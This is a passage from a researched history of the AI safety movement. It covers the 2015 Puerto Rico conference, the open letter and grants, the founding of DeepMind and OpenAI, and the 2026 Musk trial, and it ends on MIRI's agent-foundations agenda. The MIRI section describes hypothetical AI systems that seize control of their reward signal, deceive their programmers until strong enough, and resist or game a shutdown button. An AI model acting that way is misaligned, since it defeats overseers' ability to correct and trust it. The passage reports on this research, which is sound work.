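The *Independent*'s headline named only Hawking, although Russell was the only one of the four who worked in AI. Later that year Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Edge's *Will artificial intelligence spell the end of humanity?* (2016) used the remark to introduce the subject. Hawking had no special knowledge of machine learning, but editors wanted him because readers knew who he was.

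Hawking and colleagues wrote that little serious research was going on outside four small institutes. These were the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, MIRI, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded that March. Three of the four authors advised the Cambridge centre. The newspaper's notes on those three listed their university posts, books and prizes but not their ties to the institutes. Cambridge's philosophers reported the connection themselves within days, so nobody was hiding it. But an ordinary reader could not have known how closely the four eminent scientists were connected to the institutes they named.

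### The conference in Puerto Rico

Tegmark had known Bostrom for years. In 2005 they had published a paper in *Nature* on how to estimate the chance of a cosmic catastrophe, given that we would not be here to make the estimate if one had happened. Tegmark organised the Future of Life Institute's first conference with a small team that included Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna and the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Tallinn and the Cambridge centre helped pay for it.

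Tegmark wanted to end a quarrel between people in the AI field and people outside it. In *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*, he said the conversation about AI had been "completely dysfunctional". Outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning of the danger, while people in the field either weren't thinking about it or felt threatened, because they feared that talk of disaster would hurt their funding. The two groups seldom spoke, and each thought the other was crazy, reckless or unscrupulous.

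The Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers to San Juan for the first weekend of January 2015. The invitation showed a man digging his car out of three feet of snow beside a picture of the hotel's beach, and asked where they would rather be. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives no criteria for choosing guests except that it wanted the leading builders of AI together with experts in economics, law and ethics. The scientific committee had eleven members, including Russell, Norvig, all three founders of DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel of 2009. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tallinn were not on it. Norvig's and Horvitz's names could make the invitation acceptable to researchers who would have ignored one from MIRI.

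The organisers kept the press out and applied their own version of the Chatham House rule, under which nobody would share another person's talk or statements without permission. This let people change their minds or admit doubts without seeing it reported. As a result, outsiders know the programme and the guest list but very little of what anyone said.

The caption to the group photograph names 79 people. Vinge, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky attended, as did Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky's supporters from outside SL4 in 2002. Other attendees included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, who had been on the AAAI panel; Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, then at Google; and Musk.

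The organisers put the least divisive subjects first. Saturday opened with an overview and ended with three hours on jobs and economic growth. On Sunday morning the speakers discussed how and when people might build human-level AI, and were told to leave the question of whether machines would have goals until later. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" did not begin until four o'clock that afternoon, with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk and a panel that included Yudkowsky, Vinge and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Each afternoon the organisers left more than two hours free for conversation on the beach.

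Someone had advised Tegmark to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fist fights, but he told Khatchadourian that year that by the time Bostrom's session started, "people were ready to listen to each other". Bostrom remembers people who had thought each other crazy sitting down to lunch and wine and finding each other much more reasonable than they had expected. Both men wanted the conference to succeed, and Bostrom was recalling it ten years later, in The Last Invention. There was no public vote before and after, as there had been when Hanson debated Yudkowsky at Jane Street, and what the participants were willing to sign is better evidence than these recollections.

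### The open letter and the grants

Russell, Tegmark and Dewey wrote the first drafts of an open letter and a longer list of research priorities to go with it. The letter went online shortly after the conference. It said that AI could bring enormous benefits and that success in making it more capable was a good reason to also study how to make it "robust and beneficial." It also said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

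The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. These appear only in the attached document, alongside research on unemployment, the law on self-driving cars, and software that people can verify. The drafting was private, so we can only infer whether the three men avoided the words to win signatures. But they knew their audience, since Dewey worked for Bostrom and Russell had been telling sceptical colleagues about Szilard. Both Yudkowsky and a researcher who expected human-level AI in three hundred years could sign the letter in good conscience.

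The Future of Humanity Institute soon counted more than five thousand signatures, including some from influential people at Google DeepMind, Facebook and the AAAI. The signatures are strong evidence that by 2015 a researcher could support work on AI safety without embarrassment, but weak evidence that the signatories feared a catastrophe, since they could sign without saying whether they did. Bostrom saw a danger in the compromise. When Khatchadourian asked him about researchers' growing interest in privacy, jobs and driverless cars, he said he feared that it "would swallow up the concerns for the longer term", although he conceded that it might also build bridges.

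At the end of the conference, Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute began taking applications on 22 January, less than three weeks later, as Galef (2015) announced in the institute's *January 2015 Newsletter*. Nearly 300 teams applied. In July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, an average of about $190,000 each. The $7 million would have covered the Singularity Institute's spending for fourteen years at its 2011 rate.

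Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute received the largest share, $1.8 million or about a quarter of the total, mostly for a new policy research unit. Khatchadourian mentions that Bostrom's institute was also helping to evaluate the proposals. He doesn't say that anyone there judged their own application, and in a field this small it would have been hard to find competent reviewers with no connection to the applicants.

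The 300 teams that applied for grants did not necessarily share the donor's opinions. Some may have wanted the money and used the language of the letter to describe work they wanted to do anyway. But getting scientists to describe their work in that language was part of what the programme achieved. Tegmark thought much of the taboo disappeared when people saw that AI safety could mean technical papers and not just "shouting from rooftops".

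### New arguments or new people

Price already knew of Good's argument when he met Tallinn, so his account of the taxi ride is the clearest evidence that it mattered who made the argument. He then built the Cambridge centre on the assumption that others would react as he had.

Relying on famous scientists was a sensible way to deal with embarrassment. If academics were ignoring AI risk because it sounded like science fiction, a famous colleague could remove that reason by taking it seriously. But fame isn't evidence, so while Hawking's name could get a newspaper reader to consider the danger from AI, it should have had almost no effect on how likely the reader thought the danger was. Russell's opinion deserved more weight, because he knew the field and risked his standing in it.

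The new institutes also looked more independent of one another than they were. Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre and helped pay for the conference. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked for Oxford and Cambridge at the same time, and Dewey helped draft a letter published by an institute in Boston. When several institutes agreed that the problem was serious, the agreement was often among the same few dozen people.

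Reputation explains less about the AI researchers, who also had new results in their own field to consider. David McAllester, who led the AAAI panel's group on long-term questions in 2009, already thought an intelligence explosion worth taking seriously. He told Khatchadourian that it felt like "hubris" to be 99 per cent certain that the next fifty years would be safe. Few of his colleagues shared his concern at the time, and Selman remembered the general attitude as "it's not going to happen". Between that meeting and the one in Puerto Rico, neural networks trained on large amounts of data began to beat older methods at recognising speech and images. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years to describe the content of a picture. A month later Google announced a program that had captioned a photograph "Two pizzas sitting on top of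 a stove top". Poggio replied that the program didn't understand what it saw, but he attended the Puerto Rico meeting less than two months later.

Mitchell and Selman had both been on the 2009 panel and both came to Puerto Rico, so they make a useful comparison. Bostrom's book had organized the argument better by then, but the main steps were the same. The technology had changed most. Mitchell said he no longer felt, as he had twenty-five years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in what researchers knew. So the new spokesmen probably did most to persuade journalists, philosophers and donors, who could not judge the state of AI for themselves, while progress in the laboratory did more to persuade researchers.

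Researchers who saw the danger did not necessarily change their work. Later in 2015 Bostrom spoke at the Royal Society in London and afterwards talked to Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent decades developing neural networks. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He thought governments would use it to terrorise people, and he told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

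## Private meetings and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, 2009 to 2015

Hinton kept developing neural networks although he expected governments to misuse them. Other people founded AI laboratories partly because they were afraid of AI. Between 2009 and 2015, a chain of introductions linked Shane Legg to Demis Hassabis, then Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, and finally Sam Altman, and led to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. The earlier meetings left few records, but OpenAI's founders planned their laboratory partly by email, and Musk's lawsuit against two of them made many of those emails public.

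### Hassabis, Legg and Thiel

Hassabis wanted to build AI long before he had anything to do with the Singularity Institute. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, told his story at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. At about 13, Hassabis was the second-best chess player in the world for his age, and at about 16 he wrote software for a computer game that sold more than five million copies. His boss offered him a cheque worth over a million dollars in today's money to skip university, but he turned it down and studied computer science at Cambridge. He later started a games company, which failed because he demanded more advanced technology than his engineers could deliver.

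Legg had also been working on general AI before he heard Yudkowsky speak. In 2009 Hassabis heard Legg lecture on advanced AI at University College London, where both were doing research. This link in the chain has the weakest evidence because it relies on later recollection. But both men already wanted to build general AI, so the lecture didn't need to persuade either of them. Legg probably contributed more of the concern about its risks.

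By 2010 they and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to start a company. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* history based on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house he was delighted to see a chessboard in the living room.

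Mallaby's version starts a day earlier, at the Singularity Summit. Hassabis talked to Thiel about the balance between the bishop and the knight, and didn't mention his company. Thiel found him interesting and invited him to the house, where Hassabis pitched the company. The two versions are compatible, but both probably come from Hassabis, so they don't confirm each other.

Thiel and his venture capital firm became DeepMind's first major investors, putting in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million). Mallaby says they got half the company, which would value all of DeepMind at about $4.5 million. Less than four years later, Google bought it for more than 140 times that valuation. According to Mallaby, Hassabis accepted the low price because he had no other investor to turn to. Thiel's partners later became reluctant to invest more and asked where the product was.

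Jaan Tallinn's investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. People sometimes describe him as another of its original backers, which he has corrected himself, as the fund did not take part in the first round. His money helped DeepMind to grow, but only Thiel's can have determined whether it got started.

Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw nothing contradictory in building a technology he thought dangerous, because the aim was to get its benefits and "mitigate the downsides". The founders believed they were the right people to do this because they understood the risks, but anyone else who had read the same essays could believe the same about themselves.

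### Musk's lunch with Hassabis

Thiel's firm had also invested in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Hassabis met Musk at a conference the firm organised. Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory, where they had lunch in the canteen. Musk said that a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid ended civilisation on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might also be a threat, and could follow people to Mars.

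Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, dates the meeting to 2012. In his account, Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. Metz and colleagues give much the same account and about the same date. But in the version Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations, Musk broke the silence by saying that he wanted to do AI too, and then tried to buy the company. That would put the lunch near the end of 2013. The better date is 2012, because Isaacson quotes Hassabis on the visit and Mallaby was condensing a long book into a short talk.

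Musk's lawyers gave yet another starting point for his concern about AI. His 2024 complaint, as summarised in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*, traced his alarm about powerful AI in corporate hands to Google's move to buy DeepMind. This account suited a lawsuit about profit, but at the lunch Hassabis had warned him about the machines themselves, not their owners.

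The lunch may also have helped Google find DeepMind. Isaacson reports that a few weeks later Musk described the company to Google's co-founder Larry Page, a friend at whose house he often stayed. If so, a warning about AI led Musk to invest in DeepMind and then to tell its future buyer about it. But Page didn't need much encouragement, because his father had done academic work on early AI. Page wanted DeepMind after he saw its program play Atari games.

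### The sale to Google

In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students in Toronto, one of them Ilya Sutskever, published a paper on a neural network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered the three of them $12 million to work for it. Hinton held an auction instead. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Microsoft withdrew twice. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, while offers were still rising, because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

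Hassabis had always promised his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. After the auction he decided he had to sell. He and his co-founders made it a condition of the sale that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout than Google but refused these conditions, according to Metz and colleagues.

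Mallaby gives another reason why Hassabis passed over Facebook. At dinner, Mark Zuckerberg told him that AI was amazing. When Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, Zuckerberg thought they were amazing too, and Hassabis concluded that he wasn't serious.

Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, sought money for a rival bid. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet talking to Hassabis on Skype. Musk argued that Page was the wrong person to control the future of AI. According to Mallaby, Hassabis replied that Musk did not have the necessary computers. Google bought DeepMind for about $650 million and announced the purchase in January 2014.

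The founders turned down a larger payout from a buyer who would not accept the conditions, which is good evidence that their worry was sincere. The conditions worked less well as a safeguard, because the founders had little power to make Google keep its promise once it owned the company.

### One meeting of the ethics board

The board first met on 14 August 2015, about nineteen months after Google announced the deal. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to three people familiar with the meeting, say it took place in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Isaacson, who calls the board a "safety council", lists Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman among those present. He says that the board never met again, and Musk decided that it was a sham.

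Isaacson writes that this disappointment led Musk to start hosting dinners about AI safety and to ask President Obama in person for regulation, but the order of events rules this out. Isaacson himself dates the conversation with Obama to May 2015, three months before the board met. By late June, Musk had also agreed to help Altman set up a rival to Google.

Musk was hosting an oversight meeting for a company he was preparing to compete with, and Hoffman later joined the board of the competitor, OpenAI. Google may well have had little interest in outside supervision, but it also had a decent reason not to show these supervisors its most advanced work. To have a real chance of success, a board would have needed members with no laboratory of their own and a legal right to see the research and stop it.

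### Altman's emails and the launch of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Under his proposal, a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would be paid like the staff of a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation". Altman's email became an exhibit at the trial and is now in The Tech Emails Files, an online collection.

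Both men had read *Superintelligence*, and each of them met Bostrom at least once that year.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. A group of seven to ten people would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". Five people would decide how to use the technology when this wasn't obvious. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation took advice from GiveWell. Altman and Musk had also been discussing a public letter calling for regulation, which Altman now wanted to hold back until the project was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

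That summer Musk and Altman had dinner with several researchers at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley. Metz and colleagues say that Dario Amodei, who had told Tallinn in 2011 that there might be no bomb to defuse, was also around when OpenAI was founded. Isaacson reports that Musk and Altman discussed whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or with many independent ones. They preferred many, because these could keep one another in check.

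Adding more AI laboratories makes it less likely that one company will use AI to dominate everyone else, but more likely that someone will build a machine nobody can control. If each laboratory independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the risk is 5 per cent with one laboratory and 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, with five. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had mostly written about the danger of losing control, while OpenAI's founders designed their laboratory mainly to guard against domination by one company.

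Greg Brockman left Stripe in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse, he testified that he and Altman took ten potential recruits to Napa. One was Sutskever, who by then worked at Google. In a text message that November, Sutskever worried about relying on Musk. He expected the work to become very stressful and wrote that with Musk paying for it, "it will be hard to stop".

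Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk was more concerned with the structure and the publicity. He suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. He also thought the $100 million the others meant to announce would look hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told them to say $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, which is less than 4 per cent of the announced sum.

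Brockman had hoped that OpenAI would "enter the field as a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company winning. That hope lasted less than three weeks. On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" and asked Musk to let him raise salaries. The next day the founding researchers' pay rose from $175,000 to $275,000. Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned" but had right on their side.

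OpenAI publicly justified itself by its openness, but three weeks after the launch its founders privately regarded openness as temporary. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email warning that giving AI away might make the world less safe. The sender, whose name is blacked out in the exhibit, pointed him to a blog post by Scott Alexander. Sutskever agreed with much of the objection. He wrote that openness would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware if takeoff was fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He thought that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, but that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".

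### Did an insult cause OpenAI?

Musk told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI existed because Larry Page had called him a "speciesist", meaning someone biased in favour of his own species. According to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

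Page sounds more reasonable in Isaacson's version, in which he called intelligent machines the next stage of evolution and asked why machine consciousness should be worth less than human consciousness. Someone can hold that view without being indifferent to human deaths. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that Page has not commented, so Musk's account may have influenced every detailed version.

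Accounts also disagree on the date. Isaacson puts the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, put it at his 44th birthday party, also in Napa, in July 2015. Musk also testified that it happened in 2015, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). The later date has better support, but it doesn't strengthen Musk's claim.

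| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | Musk tries to keep DeepMind away from Page | Isaacson; Musk's complaint |
| October 2014 | Musk says that with AI "we're summoning the demon" | Public talk at MIT |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman proposes a rival to Google | Email |
| 24 June 2015 | Musk agrees to Altman's plan | Email |
| July 2015 | Page calls Musk a speciesist | Metz and colleagues; Musk's testimony |
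| 14 August 2015 | DeepMind's ethics board meets | Metz and colleagues |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI launches | Emails |

If the quarrel took place in July 2015, Musk had already agreed to the plan. If it took place in 2013, it may have prompted his attempt to buy DeepMind, but OpenAI was not founded until two years later. He was certainly worried about Page before the summer of 2015. Business Insider's *Elon Musk is terrified that Google CEO Larry Page will accidentally create* quotes Ashlee Vance's biography, published in May 2015, in which Musk says over dinner that Page is well-meaning but "could produce something evil by accident".

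Perhaps the two men had the same argument several times, and Musk remembers them as one. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the insult an "oft-told story", and such stories tend to get simpler. Altman's first email gives a plainer motive, that Google was ahead.

Accounts of how the friendship ended differ too. Metz and colleagues say that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk has testified that Page cut him off for recruiting Sutskever, and he said the same in a sworn deposition in September 2025, which PC Gamer quotes. Losing a leading researcher to a competitor seems more likely to have ended a friendship of more than ten years than an argument at a party.

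### What the trial settled

The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced a great deal of evidence about 2015, but, as Fortune (2026) points out, the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original mission. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (WNYC, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

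The emails weaken some of Musk's testimony and show how much founders' memories can shift in ten years, even under oath, when billions of dollars are at stake. He swore that he "came up with the idea" for OpenAI, but the earliest written proposal is Altman's, though the two may have discussed it earlier without leaving a record. Musk also said he had deliberately chosen a charity over a business, but in November 2015 he suggested an ordinary company, while Altman had proposed a nonprofit from the start. None of this shows whether Altman and Brockman later broke a promise.

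### Did the warnings start the race?

Critics have long suspected that the people who warned about AI helped start the race they feared, in which several groups hurry to build AGI because each worries about who else might get there first.

DeepMind's early funding is part of the evidence that concern about AI risk spread through informal networks. Yudkowsky's introduction led to the company's first large investment, when Hassabis had no other source of funding. Musk invested because Hassabis had frightened him about AI, and Tallinn was already giving money to the Singularity Institute when he backed DeepMind.

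Concern about AI risk also helped OpenAI recruit. As a small nonprofit, it could not easily outbid Google, DeepMind's owner, so it needed another reason for people to join. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that the new staff felt ready for the offers they expected from DeepMind, and quoted them as saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Brockman testified that Musk's name attracted some candidates and put others off.

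The most important evidence is what the founders said about their own reasons. In his email of 25 May, Altman argued that somebody would build AGI regardless, that it mattered who got there first, and that his group would be better than Google. Thiel had said much the same in 2007 about virtuous and evil people. The argument is more persuasive to people who believe in a hard takeoff, because a laboratory with a lead of a few months might then decide everyone's future. Each group that acts on this argument gives the others more reason to hurry. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would mean one mind ruling the world.

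By 2018 Musk was using the danger from AI as a reason to spend less effort on safety. Brockman recalled that when Musk announced his departure from OpenAI that February, he said there was no point in the sheep working on safety if the wolves did not. Josh Achiam, an employee, told Musk in front of the whole staff that racing to AGI sounded reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Amodei later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Amodei and his colleagues later left too, and in 2021 founded a third laboratory, Anthropic, which they meant to run more carefully than OpenAI.

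However, Hinton and his students did not need Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Thiel to make neural networks work, and their result set the big companies bidding for AI researchers. Baidu, Microsoft and Facebook all wanted these researchers badly, and nobody had to frighten the companies about AI first. When OpenAI was hiring in early 2016, one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. Google would have had Hinton's team and a great deal of computing power even if DeepMind had never existed.

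The builders also had personal ambitions. Hassabis had been determined to build AI since his teens. Mallaby attributes Musk's interest to a "will to win" and a wish to be the dominant industrialist of the century. One reader of the published emails guessed that if Page had said nothing offensive, Musk would have found some other fault in his competitors, because people like him usually believe they can do the most important job better than anyone else. That guess is hard to disprove, and it is consistent with Musk founding another AI company in 2023, this time for profit.

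### What a fair comparison would need

People would very probably have built advanced AI without the warnings, but that doesn't settle how much the warnings mattered. A fair comparison is with a world that had the same progress in neural networks and the same money from big companies, but no warnings. The question is how much later each laboratory would have started in that world, who would have run it, and how carefully.

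Without the introduction to Thiel, DeepMind would probably have been delayed only briefly, by about two years. Thiel invested in 2010, and by the end of 2012 large companies were paying tens of millions of dollars for a team of three. If Hassabis had still been looking for money then, he would surely have found some. The estimate is rough, because Google wanted DeepMind for what it had built in those two years. Records of which other investors Hassabis approached in 2010, and what they said, would help refine it. So would a comparison with companies such as Goertzel's and Peter Voss's, which were also trying to build AGI but never attracted that kind of money, though their methods also differed.

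OpenAI is a stronger example. Its founders said they started it because leaving AGI to Google would be dangerous. It also changed how its rivals behaved. Mallaby says that DeepMind was not seriously worried about competition until OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Then Hassabis told him, "This is war," and Google hurried out its own chatbot. Someone else might have given Google a similar shock if OpenAI had not.

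The comparison would also have to include any good the warnings did. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board, even if it met only once. Both laboratories hired people to work on safety, and a laboratory whose founders had never heard the argument might have hired none. Nobody has a good way to weigh any such benefit against a few years of lost time.

The participants' judgements differ. In 2023 Musk took credit for turning a "unipolar world", in which Google's DeepMind had most of the talent, into a "bipolar" one (Fortune, 2023). That year Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, so his remark shouldn't be given too much weight. At the trial, Gonzalez Rogers found it "ironic"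 that Musk was warning about extinction while building an AI company. Under cross-examination, Musk agreed that his company carried the same safety risk as other for-profit ones.

Yudkowsky has blamed Musk more than himself. He wrote on Twitter that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the harm OpenAI's launch did to humanity's chances of survival. He thought people had begun to cooperate, and that Musk had replaced this with a fight over who would own the dangerous machine. His view has some support, since Musk and DeepMind's founders had discussed AI risk at the same conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. But Google had bought DeepMind a year earlier, and its ethics board had yet to meet.

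## What the network chose to research

By the time DeepMind and OpenAI were hiring safety researchers, the network had spent more than a decade deciding what they should study, and MIRI had recently written down its answer. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build a machine that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to state good goals formally, and how to make sure the machine helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Benja Fallenstein is almost certainly the Benja Frank met at the rationality workshop in 2013.

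MIRI later retitled the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and researchers still call this kind of work "agent foundations".

### Trusting a successor

In Good's argument, a machine designs a better machine. MIRI wanted to know how the first machine could be sure that the second would behave well. The first machine can't check what its successor will do in every situation, because if it could predict every move, the successor wouldn't be any cleverer. It needs general reasons for trust, and Soares and Fallenstein thought the stakes might be high enough to require a proof.

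Suppose the machine acts only when it can prove, in some formal system of logic, that an action is safe. Its successor will follow the same rule in the same system. Before switching the successor on, the machine must prove this for every possible action:

*If the system proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.*

Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, rules this out. Under the theorem, a system of this kind can prove such a sentence only if it can already prove the second half. A machine that could trust its successor in general could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the fatal ones, so its proofs would be worthless. It could instead give the successor a weaker logic and trust that, but the successor would have to give the next machine a weaker one still, and the chain of trust would eventually end. Researchers had found only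 partial solutions, in toy models.

### Playing against a copy

MIRI's work on decision theory grew out of a similar worry, that a machine might reason badly about other machines like itself. For example, two programs might each have to choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

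Standard reasoning about cause and effect favours defection, because defecting earns one more point whatever the other program does. But if the two programs are exact copies, they will do the same thing, so cooperating is better because it earns them 2 points each, while defecting earns them 1 point each.

Soares and Fallenstein asked what happens if the other program matches your choice only 98 per cent of the time. If you treat your own choice as a guide to the other's, you can expect

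- 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 0 = 1.96 points from cooperating
- 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04 points from defecting.

With these scores, cooperating gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of a match is above 75 per cent. It is hard to say when this reasoning is justified, because a program's choice doesn't physically affect the other program. Nobody had a general theory of what counts as a copy, or of what would follow if a program did something its code rules out.

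The agenda's most promising leads came from the network. Wei Dai, the cryptographer from the Extropians list, had proposed a new decision theory. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Paul Christiano and others had written programs that read each other's code and cooperate when each can prove that the other will, without letting defectors exploit them.

### Saying what people want

Even a perfect reasoner needs a goal. Suppose you want a machine to make as much diamond as possible, and you define diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. The machine then learns quantum physics and replaces its model of the world with one that doesn't contain atoms in the form you described. It now has to work out what your definition refers to in the new model.

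Human values are much harder to define than diamond. Soares and Fallenstein thought nobody could write them all out, so a machine would have to learn them from examples. But if the machine is shown happy people labelled "good" and suffering people labelled "bad", the simplest rule that fits may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy. The machine might then build many smiling mannequins. Soares and Fallenstein proposed that the machine should identify what its examples leave open, such as whether the smiling figures have to be human, and ask.

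Soares and Fallenstein agreed with Yudkowsky that one can understand a goal without sharing it. For example, people know that natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to children, but use contraceptives anyway.

The agenda also criticised a measure of machine intelligence that Shane Legg had devised with Marcus Hutter, which scores a program by how much reward it collects. Soares and Fallenstein argued that the highest-scoring programs would probably be those that seize control of the reward signal. They argued that punishing such attempts would only teach a program to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed.

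### Accepting correction

The first version of any machine will contain mistakes, so its makers need to be able to change it or turn it off. MIRI called a machine that allows this "corrigible". The institute's favourite test case was a shutdown button, and Burden et al. summarise why nobody could make one work.

Suppose the machine gets 10 points for finishing its task. If being shut down is worth 5, the machine will try to keep people away from the shutdown button. If it is worth 15, the machine will try to get them to press it, perhaps by frightening them. Setting the value at 10 seems to remove both motives, but it encourages gambling. The machine can try something with an even chance of scoring 20 or 0, and get itself shut down whenever it is heading for 0. This averages 15 points, more than the 10 it would get for simply finishing the task, so it has a reason to take risks that its owners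 would never accept.

### The machine they had in mind

All these problems concern the same imaginary machine, a single agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those numbers. A fairly small group of programmers builds it. It then improves itself or designs a successor, and everything afterwards depends on whether the first version reasoned correctly.

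Soares and Fallenstein wrote that the work on their agenda would help whether such machines were ten years away or a hundred. But the demand for proof makes the most sense in a hard takeoff, which would leave no time to find mistakes by testing.

### Why these problems

The network chose problems that suited its members. Yudkowsky's essays attracted readers who liked probability and logic, and the invitation-only list on decision theory gave the best of them something to work on. The network kept recruiting in the same way. One of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants paid for a summer programme for school pupils such as International Mathematical Olympiad competitors, with classes on AI, cognitive biases and choosing a career that does a lot of good.

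The problems also suited an institute with little money, because a few theorists could work on them without the data, computers and engineers that machine learning experiments need. MIRI gave intellectual reasons for its choices, saying it wanted problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that humans couldn't safely leave to an early AI. For instance, although it thought methods for proving ordinary programs correct were crucial, it left them out because an active community was already working on them.

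Choosing neglected problems is a sensible way to divide up work, but it meant that few outsiders were qualified to check MIRI's results or had any reason to. The agenda lists 15 open problems and cites a further discussion of each. Twelve of these discussions are by MIRI's staff or published by MIRI. The other three are by researchers at Bostrom's institute and by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can. The agenda draws on established work by logicians and philosophers, and a few of the papers went to outside journals and workshops. But a reader would have found hardly any independent opinion on whether these were the right problems.

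Soares and Fallenstein defended theoretical work with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a player's next move doesn't follow necessarily from the position. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts should approximate. MIRI hoped to describe a similar ideal for general intelligence.

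The agenda makes a good case that theory can help, but it doesn't show that theory has to come first. It acknowledges that people have often built things before they understood them. A LessWrong user who had enjoyed the paper raised this objection in a comment under *MIRI's technical research agenda*, doubting that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The user had found even a primitive prototype "immensely valuable in thinking about safety".

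### What the 2015 grants paid for

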